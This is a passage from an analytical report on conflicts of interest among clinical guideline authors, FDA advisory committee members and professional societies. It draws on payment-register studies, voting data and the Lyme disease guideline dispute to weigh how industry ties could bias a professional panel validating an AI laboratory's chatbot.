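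Even so, Open Payments misses a good part of a typical panel. The Michigan State Medical Society's *Review Open Payments Data Attributed to You by May 15th* (2026) lists physicians, physician assistants and several kinds of advanced nurse as recipients, but no psychologists, pharmacists or statisticians. Open Payments also omits authors who work abroad, and fees from insurers, law firms and anyone else who does not make or distribute medical products.

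The database can also make a panel look more conflicted than it is. It includes payments such as a lunch from a company whose products are unrelated to the guideline. Researchers often count these payments as conflicts, though many would not meet the risk-based definition.

### What the comparisons found

The widest survey is *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2021), a systematic review of 37 studies covering 14,764 guideline authors. It found that 45% of the authors had at least one financial conflict. In the ten studies that checked for undisclosed payments, 32% of authors had received them.

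The 45% is an average across studies whose rates ranged from 6% to 100%. Rates vary by specialty and are highest in oncology, neurology and gastroenterology. They also depend on the study's method, since a study that relies on what authors declare will find fewer conflicts than one that checks a register.

Mooghali, Glick and colleagues (2023), in *Financial conflicts of interest among US physician authors*, compared disclosures with payment records. They took the 2020 guideline with the most authors from each of 20 US specialty societies and searched the Open Payments database for any drug or device company payments over three years. Of the 270 US physicians who wrote the guidelines, 101 (37.4%) had declared a tie to industry, while the database listed payments to 199 (73.7%).

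| What the author declared | What Open Payments showed | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 68 (25.2%) |
| Nothing | Payments | 101 (37.4%) |
| Ties | The same ties | 4 (1.5%) |
| Ties | Those ties and more | 23 (8.5%) |
| Ties | Only some of those ties | 14 (5.2%) |
| Ties | Some of those ties missing, and others added | 60 (22.2%) |

Declarations matched the database for 72 authors (26.7%), 68 of whom had nothing to declare. Only four authors with industry ties declared them completely and correctly.

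Some of the other mismatches between authors' disclosures and the database may not reflect evasion. Fourteen authors declared more than the database showed, possibly because the database was wrong. Societies also asked about different periods. Seven asked only about the past 12 months, so an author could follow the instructions exactly and still fail a three-year test. When Mooghali and colleagues applied each society's own period, the fairest test in the study, 160 authors (59.3%) had still omitted or understated payments.

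The 199 authors had received $98.7 million, about four-fifths of it research funding paid through an institution, and they disclosed roughly three-quarters of the total. More authors left out money paid directly to them (175) than research funding paid through an institution (76). Many of the undisclosed direct payments were for meals, but meals made up only about 5% of their value. The rest was for research and for things like consulting, speaking and travel.

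Panel chairs, who run the discussion, did no better. Open Payments showed payments to 18 of the 22 chairs, and Mooghali and colleagues found that none of those 18 had disclosed them accurately.

European registers show a similar pattern, although the causes differ. In Denmark, physicians need official permission to work for a drug company, and the authorities publish their names. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) checked 45 guidelines on drug treatment against this list. Of the 254 physician authors, 135 (53%) had a tie to a drug company, but only one guideline disclosed any conflicts. The ties were substantial, since the list leaves out conference travel and fees for a single talk, and 83 of the 135 physicians were consultants, advisory board members or employees.

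Hardly anyone had asked Danish guideline authors about conflicts of interest, so refusals to answer were rare. Six of the 14 societies had a manual for writing guidelines, but none of the manuals included a policy on conflicts of interest.

About 8.5% of Danish physicians had a registered tie to a drug company, compared with 53% of the guideline authors. Companies and guideline committees presumably both look for recognised experts on a treatment. An AI laboratory that wants advice on antidepressants will probably approach the same people.

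*Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines in Spain* (Martín-Benlloch, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, 2026) checked 60 guidelines against the payments that drug companies list on their websites. The study counted people once for each guideline they worked on, which gave 810 authorships. Of these, 137 (16.9%) had an accurate declaration, while 430 (53.1%) had either an inaccurate declaration or none despite earlier payments.

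That 16.9% reflects both missing and inaccurate declarations. For 376 authorships the guideline carried no declaration, and four societies, including the neurologists and the paediatricians, published none for any author. Another 138 had declarations that the researchers could not check, because the only payments on record came in the year of publication or later. Of the remaining 296 declarations, which could be checked, 137 (46%) were accurate. A society could fix missing declarations by requiring authors to fill in a form and publishing it, but inaccurate ones are harder to fix because those authors had already filled in a form and got it wrong.

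Declarations in guidelines from the Spanish health ministry were more accurate. Martín-Benlloch and colleagues found no inaccurate declarations among 100 authorships in psychiatry and ophthalmology, although they could not verify 37 of them. The Spanish Society of Pneumology and Thoracic Surgery had accurate declarations for 12 of 15 authorships, so a professional body can also obtain mostly accurate declarations.

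In three samples of guideline authors, a declaration of no conflicts was wrong more often than it was right, though some of the undeclared payments were small or irrelevant. In the US sample, 101 of the 169 authors who declared no ties (60%) had payments on record. In Spain, the share was 56% among those the researchers could check. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, found 54% among 149 US eye-care guideline authors.

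### The psychiatric manual

Psychiatry also has a well-studied case, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which defines the conditions that psychiatrists diagnose. The manual is not a treatment guideline, but a panel that broadens a diagnosis also expands the market for the drugs that treat it.

*Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (Davis, Diianni and colleagues, 2024) examined the current edition of the DSM, published in 2022. Of the 168 people who worked on it, 92 were US physicians whom the researchers could trace in Open Payments. Companies paid 55 of them (60%) a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019. Individual totals ranged from under $14 to $2.7 million, according to The Hospitalist (2024), and 71% of the money was for research. Nineteen people received a total of $1.8 million for services such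 as speaking at company events, which medical ethicists regard as especially compromising.

"Undisclosed" here means that the public never saw the disclosures. The association told The Hospitalist that every contributor had declared their interests to it, that chairs and steering committee members could have no more than $5,000 of industry income, and that a standing committee had flagged conflicts so that others could review the text concerned. These safeguards may well have worked, but the association did not publish contributors' disclosures as it had for the previous edition, so outsiders had to take its word. A laboratory or a patient relying on a society's verdict about a chatbot would be in the same position if the society collected declarations but did not publish them.

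Disclosing ties to industry has not obviously discouraged them. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012) reports that nearly 70% of task force members for the previous edition had links to drug companies, up from 57% for the edition before, despite a new conflict-of-interest policy.

### Intellectual conflicts

Allen Frances, who chaired the task force for an earlier edition of the manual, thinks money is the smaller problem. He told The Hospitalist that people who spend their careers on a diagnosis become attached to it and always favour expanding it. Payment registers would not reveal this attachment, but intellectual conflicts are easier to check than financial ones because researchers publish under their own names.

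*Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) searched the publications of 737 authors of 39 guidelines. It counted an author as having an intellectual conflict if they had written a study that the guideline reviewed, an editorial for or against one of its recommendations, or an earlier guideline on the subject. By this definition, 473 authors (64%) had at least one conflict. The rate was 71% among specialists in the guideline's field and 14% among methodologists, who are experts in weighing evidence.

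Four of the 39 guidelines reported that someone had recused themselves, and none of the recusals was over an intellectual conflict. This is probably because 84% of authors on the typical cardiology panel had such a conflict, so recusing them all would have left only two or three voters on a panel of 15.

The 64% is also less alarming than it sounds. Brems and colleagues set no time limit, and their definition includes anyone who has served on a previous panel, so the figure partly reflects experience. The researcher who has argued for ten years that antidepressants should be reduced very slowly would count, but the society and its critics can learn her position from her articles without relying on her declaration.

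### The chance of a conflicted majority

A single panellist with a conflict can be outvoted, so it matters how often conflicted panellists form a majority. If a society appoints 15 panellists and each has a 45% chance of a financial conflict, the average from the 2021 review, the expected number with conflicts is about seven (15 × 0.45 = 6.75), one short of a majority.

The probability of exactly *k* conflicted members is C(15, *k*) × 0.45^*k* × 0.55^(15 − *k*), where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 15. That gives 16.5% for eight members, 10.5% for nine, 5.1% for ten and 2.5% for eleven or more. These add up to about 35%, so roughly one panel in three would have a conflicted majority by chance alone.

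The result depends heavily on whether the society counts declared or recorded ties. If each panellist's chance of a conflict were 37.4%, the share of authors who declared ties in the US study, the probability that most of the panel had conflicts would be 16%. At 73.7%, the share with recorded payments, it would be 98%. A society that relied on its own disclosure forms could sincerely believe that most of its panel was independent when it almost certainly was not.

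Panellists from a specialty society work in the same field and deal with the same companies, so their conflicts are correlated. This arithmetic leaves out that correlation. Suppose half of all panels come from specialties where 20% of experts have a conflict and half from specialties where 70% do. The average is still 45%, but the probability that most panellists have a conflict is 0.4% in the first group and 95% in the second. Across all panels, that probability rises from 35% to 48%.

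In Denmark, Bindslev and colleagues found conflicts of interest among 23% of paediatric guideline authors and 73% of cardiology guideline authors. *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Murayama, 2023) found that all 27 authors on Japan's rheumatoid arthritis guideline had taken personal payments from drug companies.

The same clustering occurs within psychiatry. On several of the manual's panels, including the one for bipolar disorders, more than 70% of members had industry funding. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the study of the manual, said ties were most common where drugs are the first treatment. A society choosing people to judge a chatbot's advice on sertraline is recruiting from such an area, so the average rate of industry ties across medicine would be a poor estimate for its panel.

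### Payments from AI companies

Researchers could check all these financial declarations because someone other than the author had recorded the payments. Most payments from AI companies to professionals have no such record.

Whether a company must report its payments under the US rules depends on what it sells. According to CMS's *Reporting Entities*, updated in June 2026, a manufacturer must report if it makes at least one product that Medicare, Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program pays for. A device counts only if the company must also get FDA approval or notify the FDA before selling it. A company whose only product is a general chatbot meets neither condition. A larger technology company that sells a qualifying device, but earns less than 10% of its revenue from such products, must report only the payments related to them, so its fees to psychiatrists for scoring a general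 chatbot's answers would not appear in the database.

*As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque* (Palmer, 2025) describes how David-Dan Nguyen, a urology trainee in Toronto, noticed that a widely used set of cancer guidelines had recommended an AI tool for prostate cancer. He searched Open Payments for money from the tool's maker to doctors or hospitals and found none. But the FDA had not authorised the tool at the time, so either the company had paid nobody or it had no duty to report its payments. An outsider therefore had no way to check whether the company had paid anyone on the guideline panel.

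Nguyen and his colleagues then looked at nearly 850 AI devices that the FDA had authorised, and could link fewer than 10% of them to payments between 2017 and 2023. In *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025) found only 95 of 390 AI device companies in the database, which they attribute to many companies having made no reportable payments. Nguyen suspects that a large majority of the missing companies did have financial relationships with clinicians but fell outside the reporting rules. One of his co-authors says this is partly because hospitals often buy imaging software as part of a larger package, so no insurer pays for the software itself.

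The payments that do appear are growing and are concentrated in certain specialties. Bergman and colleagues counted $59.3 million in non-research payments to 46,315 clinicians over the seven years, with the annual total rising from $5.3 million to $14.5 million. About 75% of cardiac electrophysiologists, who treat heart rhythm disorders, received a payment, compared with 2% of internists. Most recipients got meals, and the average payment was small. Shah told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the figures exclude payments related to AI tools the FDA does not review, such as software that takes notes during appointments or drafts replies to patients.

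Other countries' registers offer little help. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) describes databases of payments by drug and device companies. Industry associations run most of these databases, and many let physicians keep their names out. The main exceptions are France, Portugal and the United States, where the law requires companies to disclose payments. The gap is wider outside medicine, since Open Payments does not list lawyers, accountants or engineers.

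The clinicians OpenAI has hired are obvious candidates for a society's validation panel. If one of them joined a panel judging an OpenAI model, or a competitor's, neither the society nor the public could look up what OpenAI had paid her. They would have to rely on her to declare the payment or on the company to publish it.

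## Do conflicts of interest change what panels recommend?

Conflicts of interest probably make panels somewhat more favourable to the products they judge, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that conflicts are common. Researchers can count conflicts just by checking a list of authors against a payment register, but measuring their effect would require knowing what the same panel would have recommended without conflicts, which nobody can observe.

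An overlap between payments and recommendations is weak evidence that the payments influenced the recommendations. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Shnier, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016) examined 28 Canadian guidelines. In 15 of them, at least one author had declared a tie to the maker of a drug that the guideline recommended as a first treatment. This could easily happen without any bias. Suppose ten companies sell drugs for a condition, and each of 15 panellists has ties to three of them at random. The probability that a given company has no tie to anyone on the panel is 0.7^15, or about 0.5%, so whichever drug the panel recommends, at least one panellist almost certainly has a tie to its maker.

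### Why cause is hard to establish

If psychiatrists with ties to an AI laboratory are more likely to approve its chatbot, the money may have made them more lenient, but there are other possible explanations. The laboratory may have hired them because they already thought that chatbots should explain how to stop an antidepressant. They may also understand chatbots better than their colleagues do, and be right to approve this one. And if good products attract more experts to work on them, ties and approval would be correlated across products even if every panellist were impartial.

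These explanations have different consequences for a professional society choosing its panel. If payments change people's minds, ending the payments would help. If the laboratory hires people who already agree with it, ending the payments would not change their views, but leaving them off would still prevent the laboratory from biasing the panel. If the people it pays know more than anyone else, leaving them off could make the panel's verdict worse.

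Asking panellists doesn't settle whether conflicts of interest change recommendations. In a 2011 review, Norris and colleagues cited a survey in which 7% of guideline authors thought their industry relationships had influenced their own conclusions, while 19% thought such relationships had influenced their colleagues' recommendations. Otherwise, the review found only case studies in which a guideline seemed to benefit its authors.

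### What the pooled studies found

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) made a more systematic comparison in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewing 21 studies and pooling those with suitable data. They calculated a relative risk by dividing the rate of favourable recommendations in documents with financial conflicts by the rate in documents without them.

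| What the studies compared | Number | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces, such as editorials | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews of the literature | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If 40 of every 100 guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug, a relative risk of 1.26 means that about 50 of every 100 guidelines with conflicts would. The interval runs from about 37 to 68, so the data are compatible with a large bias, no effect, or conflicts making panels slightly less favourable. They are hard to reconcile with conflicts doubling the rate of favourable recommendations or cutting it by much more than 7%. However, the interval accounts only for chance, and the true effect could lie outside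 it if the two groups of guidelines differ systematically in other ways.

Lima and colleagues, who still relied on this review in 2023, concluded from the interval that the influence of conflicts on recommendations remains uncertain. Nejstgaard and colleagues read the same result as part of a pattern, since the estimates for all four kinds of document are in the same direction and the combined interval excludes 1. They had not planned the combined analysis, and it assumes that editorials and guidelines are similar enough to pool. Their reading still seems the better one on the direction of the effect, though its size is much less certain.

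The underlying studies have serious weaknesses. Only one of the 21 had adequate methods throughout, by criteria the reviewers concede were strict. Fifteen compared documents that differed in more than conflicts of interest, such as guidelines on different drugs or for different patients. Using GRADE, the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

The measured effect is probably smaller than the real one, because eleven of the studies identified conflicts only from what the documents disclosed. Many authors who receive payments declare none, so some documents in the "no conflict" group had conflicts too. This would usually make the groups look more alike than they were.

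Two small studies each compared a pair of guidelines on the same product, one with financial conflicts and one without. One pair concerned the psoriasis drug efalizumab. In both pairs, only the guideline with conflicts was favourable. This suggests that conflicts may affect recommendations, but two guidelines on the same drug can differ in many other ways.

The review also compared documents in which most authors had conflicts of interest to those in which a minority did. It found no difference, but it had too little data to rule one out. It could not determine whether a chair's conflict matters more than an ordinary member's, because none of the studies reported the necessary information.

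Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a longer version of the same review, advises patients and doctors to prefer guidelines by authors without financial conflicts. That is reasonable when an equally good guideline by such authors exists, but one whose authors have conflicts isn't necessarily wrong.

### A direct test in diabetes

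*Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2013) examined more specifically whether panels favour the particular companies that pay their members, using 13 guidelines on type 2 diabetes. Two of the researchers listed the drugs each guideline recommended, without knowing which organisation had written it or what its authors had disclosed. The team then tested whether a guideline was more likely to recommend a drug when more of its authors, or its chair, had ties to the drug's maker.

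They found no significant relationship, although ties were common. On average, 30% of a guideline's authors had a financial interest in the maker of a patented drug that the guideline recommended. The American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists recommended patented drugs from five manufacturers, and its panel had ties to all five.

This result counts against the crude theory that panels reward whoever pays them, but a sample of 13 guidelines could easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers also counted a drug as recommended if the guideline considered it suitable for any group of patients, even with significant restrictions, so they would not have detected a panel moving its members' favourite drug from third choice to first. A panel with ties to every manufacturer might also favour newer drugs in general without favouring any one company.

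US guidelines, however, were more likely to recommend a specific drug, and larger panels were less likely to do so. Norris and colleagues said they could not judge whether any recommendation was biased, because several drugs are usually reasonable and there is no agreed right answer to compare with. Researchers would face the same difficulty in judging whether a panel's advice on how freely a chatbot should discuss stopping sertraline was biased.

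### Votes on FDA advisory committees

Individual bias is easier to see in FDA advisory committees, because several members vote on the same product after hearing the same evidence. The committees' work also resembles AI validation more closely than guideline-making does, since they usually judge one company's product at a time. The members are outside experts, and the FDA generally follows their advice, though it doesn't have to.

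Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled three studies covering 17,816 votes. Members with a financial conflict were 14% more likely to vote for approval, with a confidence interval of 7% to 21%. This is the most precise estimate in their review, but it does not show whether the payments came before or after the members formed their opinions.

The kind of tie seems to matter. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members who also had ties to its competitors. For each group she reported an odds ratio, which is the group's odds of voting yes divided by the odds for members with no ties.

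| Member's ties | Odds ratio | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

If members without ties split evenly on a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises the chance of a yes vote from 50% to about 60%, and a ratio of 4.97 raises it to about 83%. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a summary from the study's publisher, reports that members who owned part of the sponsor or spoke for it, and had no similar ties to competitors, were also more likely to vote for it. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties. Members with ties only to competitors showed no detectable bias.

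The study doesn't establish very firmly that members with ties to both sides differ from those with ties to the sponsor alone. The 95% interval for members with ties to both sides, worked back from the *p*-value, runs from about 0.8 to 1.8, which includes the 1.49 for members with ties to the sponsor alone. If the difference is real, a natural explanation is that someone who works for several companies has less reason to please any one of them. The interval for advisory board members runs from about 1.6 to 15, so their leaning is probably real but could be modest or very large. Much of it may also come from selection, because a company has good reason to fill its advisory board with people who believe in its drug.

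Biased votes need not change the result. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported on a study by prominent critics of the FDA, who recounted the votes at 221 meetings without the members who had financial ties and found that no outcome changed. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's findings if most votes were not close and few voters had ties. In her data, about 13% of the members of a typical committee had conflicts. But a recount removes only the conflicted members' votes, not the effect of anything they said to persuade the others.

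A later study, *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021), found no link between conflicts of interest and votes at 34 meetings of the FDA's committee on gastrointestinal drugs. But only 33 of the 476 votes came from members with ties to the sponsor, which is too few to reliably detect a shift of ten percentage points.

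Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval when conflicts were defined by the FDA's own narrow measure, but significantly less likely when they were defined more broadly. If the direction of the effect depends on the definition, "has a financial tie" is too coarse a category to explain how people vote.

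Cooper and Golec also examined what happened after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts. The committees' average expertise fell sharply, and members voted for approval more often. Expertise predicted votes better than conflicts did, so the law may have removed some of the people who were best at finding a drug's faults. The increase in approval votes could also reflect a change in the drugs under review. Either way, a society should not assume that a panel without conflicts of interest will be stricter.

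Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, tried to separate bias from knowledge. They combined members' votes with data on their publications, research grants and fields of expertise, and estimated a model in which a financial tie can be associated with both a general tendency to vote yes and greater skill. Members with ties were more likely to support a drug and were also more skilled. Removing the ties changed the probability of a favourable vote only slightly.

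### The Lyme disease guideline

In a rare case, a second panel, whose members had been checked for conflicts of interest, reviewed a disputed guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA). In that 2006 guideline on Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, the society found no convincing evidence that the infection persists after the recommended treatment. It advised against further antibiotics for patients whose symptoms continued. A smaller rival, the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society, holds that the infection can persist and may need prolonged treatment. Insurers used the IDSA guideline to refuse to pay for prolonged treatment.

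Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, opened an antitrust investigation, on the theory that a dominant society might be using its standard to shut out competitors. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's Investigation Reveals Flawed Lyme Disease Guideline Process* (2008) lists what he found:

- The society had not checked panellists for conflicts before appointing them, and several had financial interests in drug companies, diagnostic tests, patents or insurers.
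- The chairman, who already doubted that chronic Lyme disease exists, had picked a like-minded panel without the required scrutiny.
- The society had told experts with other views that the panel was full, then enlarged it.
- An earlier panel had removed a member who would not join its consensus.
- The society had cited a neurology guideline as independent support, although the two panels shared members and both chairmen sat on both.

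The chairman called the financial allegations absurd, arguing that nobody profits much from short courses of generic antibiotics. His argument addresses only drug sales. A guideline that requires laboratory tests can benefit people who hold patents on tests, and one that restricts treatment can benefit insurers. But Blumenthal's findings were never tested in court. In *Agreement ends investigation* (2008), the society stressed that Blumenthal had filed no complaint and that it had paid no fine.

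Under the settlement, the guideline stayed in effect while a new panel reviewed it. Blumenthal and the society jointly chose a medical ethicist, Howard Brody, to screen the members. The panel took public submissions for 180 days and heard 18 speakers at a hearing broadcast online. The eight members upheld every recommendation, one by seven votes to one and the rest unanimously (Lantos, Charini and colleagues, 2010, *Final Report of the Lyme Disease Review Panel*).

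The new panel relied on randomised trials to assess prolonged antibiotics. The trials had shown little benefit and considerable risk, including bloodstream infections from intravenous lines. The panel had also received many case reports and testimonials from patients who felt better on long treatment, but these had no comparison groups, and some of the patients may not have had Lyme disease.

### Process and content

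Blumenthal said the investigation was "always about the IDSA's guidelines process -- not the science". The case partly supports that distinction, because the first panel's appointment was badly flawed, yet a panel with different members and a conflict check reached the same conclusions. A bad process is a reason to re-examine a recommendation, but it does not show that the recommendation is false.

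It is unclear how much the second panel's agreement proves. Johnson and Stricker (2010), in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, argue that its review was not impartial either. They are parties to the dispute, since both were directors of the rival society and testified to the panel, and Johnson had helped to devise the antitrust case. Some of their objections still deserve an answer. Most of the new panellists belonged to the IDSA, and the chair was a former IDSA president. The society could therefore have an organisational conflict even though the panellists had passed the ethicist's check.

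Johnson and Stricker object that Brody excluded from the panel any physician who earned more than $10,000 a year from treating Lyme disease. They deny that such fees are a conflict of interest, which is unconvincing because a doctor whose income depends on long courses of treatment has a stake in whether the guideline allows them. But the rule also removed most of the doctors who disagreed with the guideline, while an infectious disease specialist who sees few Lyme patients would pass whatever her opinions. A financial test that looks neutral can therefore determine which side of a medical argument is represented on the panel.

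The voting rule was also disputed. The settlement let a recommendation stand only if at least 75% of the panel, or six of its eight members, supported it. The members split four to four over a sentence that made laboratory tests necessary to confirm most forms of Lyme disease beyond the early rash. Under this rule, a tie would mean revising the sentence. According to Johnson and Stricker, the panel initially applied the rule in reverse, so that a tie left the text unchanged, and Blumenthal objected. The final report treated the sentence as a statement in the summary rather than a recommendation. Lantos and colleagues say the panel split over whether the sentence needed changing or clarifying, and they suggest that future authors address patients who probably have the disease but whose test results are unclear.

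Anyone can read the trials behind the panel's conclusion about antibiotics, so accepting it does not require trusting the panel. Trust matters more for the many recommendations with little evidence behind them. By Johnson and Stricker's count, 38 of the guideline's 71 recommendations rested on expert opinion, the weakest grade of evidence. Members of the same society may agree with those only because they share the same training. A verdict on a chatbot's advice about sertraline would probably be closer to these recommendations than to the one on antibiotics, so it would be harder to excuse flaws in how the society chose its panel by pointing to the data.

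### What to expect from a panel judging one company's AI model

A panellist who judges one laboratory's chatbot for a psychiatric society may have ties to that laboratory, to its rivals, or to both. The FDA votes, the nearest precedent, suggest that a panellist who works only for the laboratory under review is the most likely to favour it. Serving on the laboratory's advisory board would be a stronger warning sign of bias than occasional paid work. Panellists who work for several laboratories may vote much like those who work for none, although there is little evidence for this.

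The effect of ties to competitors is harder to predict. Pham-Kanter detected no bias among members with ties to competitors alone, but members with honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less favourable to the sponsor. Ties to competitors could matter more in AI, where a few laboratories compete closely and one laboratory's failed validation could directly help another. A drug sponsor's competitor may sell a somewhat different treatment to somewhat different patients.

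The effect on a verdict depends on how many panellists have ties and how close the decision is. Suppose the chatbot is borderline, so that each of 15 panellists without ties has a 50% chance of passing it, and everyone votes independently. A tie only to the laboratory might raise that chance to 60%, roughly as Pham-Kanter found for such ties in general. A seat on its advisory board might raise it to 85%, the figure that she gave for the strongest ties according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. The chance that a majority passes the chatbot would then be:

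| Panellists with ties to the laboratory | If ties raise a yes vote to 60% | If ties raise a yes vote to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 of 15 | 54% | 65% |
| 7 of 15 | 64% | 92% |
| All 15 | 79% | Over 99% |

Two panellists with ties out of 15 is about the usual share on the FDA committees. A society that recruited mainly from clinicians a laboratory had already hired could end up near the bottom of the table. Ordinary ties would rarely win a recommendation for a chatbot that almost everyone considered dangerous, so the risk is greatest for borderline products, where a laboratory most needs outside advice.

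These figures come from votes on drugs, and nobody has shown that they hold for AI models, let alone for lawyers or engineers judging AI in their own fields. They also cover only the final vote. FDA committee members vote on data from trials whose main outcomes others chose, whereas a validation panel may write the rubric that produces the score. A psychiatrist who decides how many points a chatbot earns for referring users to their prescribers can change its score before anyone votes, and a study of votes would not detect this.

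## How does industry money reach the professional body itself?

Most professional bodies that write clinical guidelines take money from companies that make drugs or medical devices, and their guidelines hardly ever mention it. This money creates an organisational conflict of interest even when no panellist has one. Several specialty societies also have commercial deals with AI companies, whose products they may one day have to judge.

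### What a company could withdraw

Money can reach a professional body through at least eight channels, and each gives a company that dislikes a verdict something to withdraw.

| Channel | What the company pays for | What it could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Direct funding of a guideline | Evidence reviews, meetings and staff | Money to finish or update the guideline |
| Grants | Courses, research or awards | The programme and the jobs that depend on it |
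| Conference exhibitions | Booths and sponsored sessions | Fees that may decide whether the meeting makes a profit |
| Advertising | Space in journals and newsletters | Future bookings, without giving a reason |
| Corporate membership | An annual fee for access to leaders | The fee |
| Payments to leaders | Consulting, talks or research | A leader's own income or research funding |
| Content licences | Use of guidelines and journals | The renewal fee, and the body's place in a widely used product |
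| Certification fees | An assessment and the right to advertise it | The next application, by choosing a more lenient certifier |

A company can influence a professional body without threatening anyone. Suppose a psychiatric society earns $2 million a year by licensing its guidelines to an AI laboratory. If its treasurer thinks that failing the laboratory's chatbot would raise the chance of losing the licence from 10% to 40%, failing it has an expected cost of $600,000 a year. The board could act on that figure without saying anything to the panel, for example by appointing a more lenient chair.

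The society's exposure also depends on how many companies pay it. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis reported that almost 80% of the European Society of Cardiology's annual budget comes from industry. A society like that could not risk offending all its sponsors, but it could probably survive losing any one of them. A psychiatric society with a single large AI licence might take far less industry money and still be more vulnerable to one company.

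Payments to leaders don't appear in a society's accounts. In a 2020 BMJ study, Ray Moynihan and colleagues found that 72% of 328 leaders of ten influential US medical associations had financial ties to industry. The payments totaled almost $130 million, most of it for research. The median was $212 among leaders of the American Psychiatric Association and more than $500,000 at the American Society of Clinical Oncology, so a laboratory should check payments to the board of the society it is considering.

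### What guideline makers took and disclosed

*Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, PLoS Medicine, 2016) provides the fullest evidence on organisations' own funding. It covers 95 national and international organisations whose 290 guidelines appeared in a US government database in 2012. Two-thirds were professional associations, and most of the others focused on a particular disease. The researchers read all 95 organisations' websites and received survey answers from 65 of them.

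Sixty of the 95 organisations (63%) reported taking money from drug or device companies, and 64 used their websites to ask for it. The true share is probably higher, because 30 organisations did not answer the survey and the count includes only what organisations chose to report.

| Type of company money | Guidelines with any statement about it | Guidelines disclosing that it existed |
|---|---|---|
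| Direct funding of the guideline | 188 (65%) | 18 (6%) |
| Panellists' financial ties | 147 (51%) | 117 (40%) |
| The organisation's own ties | 4 (1%) | 4 (1%) |

More than half of the guidelines named the organisation itself as a funder. This can be accurate and still hide industry money, because an organisation can pay for a guideline with money it earned from industry exhibitors.

Most organisations had rules on financial conflicts. Of the 60 that described their procedures, 59 required panellists to disclose financial conflicts, and 47 barred companies from paying for a guideline directly. They gave less attention to their own conflicts. Only 24 had a standing committee to oversee these, and only 15 had a procedure for handling policy violations.

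Some organisations also broke their own policies. Of the 41 that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, 25 (61%) had produced a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to companies. Nine of the 55 that promised to publish panellists' conflicts had issued a guideline without a conflict statement, and three of the 47 that barred direct company funding had issued a guideline that disclosed such funding.

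Some of this gap may come from how it was measured. Campsall and colleagues asked about policies between December 2013 and April 2014, so some organisations may have adopted the majority rule after their 2012 guidelines came out. A society might also count only ties to companies with a stake in the guideline, whereas the researchers counted ties to any drug or device company. Still, a laboratory choosing a society would learn more from who sat on the society's last few panels than from its policy.

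Organisations with more procedures for managing conflicts of interest wrote guidelines that were less favourable to industry's products. Campsall and colleagues used a list of 18 possible procedures. For each additional procedure an organisation had, its guidelines contained 9% fewer recommendations for patented products and 32% more against them. Five additional procedures would therefore mean about 38% fewer recommendations for these products and four times as many against, although the average guideline had only 0.2 recommendations against them. The procedures may not be the cause, because an organisation that is already wary of industry will probably adopt more procedures and write more sceptical guidelines.

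Canadian evidence is similar. Shnier and colleagues found that 19 of the 39 organisations behind a set of guidelines from 2012 and 2013 reported ties to drug companies on their websites. For eight guidelines, those companies included the maker of a drug that the guideline recommended as a first treatment.

The share was higher among Canadian guidelines published between 2016 and 2018. Of the 15 medical societies and disease groups that listed their funders online, 14 had industry funding, each from at least one company that made a drug its guideline recommended. This count included sponsors of annual meetings, which Shnier and colleagues had left out, so industry funding may not have become more common. None of the 14 disclosed its industry funding in its guideline. Eight guidelines listed only non-industry funders, including the organisation itself, but at least six of those eight organisations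 took industry money. Guidelines from three government-sponsored bodies reported no industry funding.

### A guideline that four drug companies paid for

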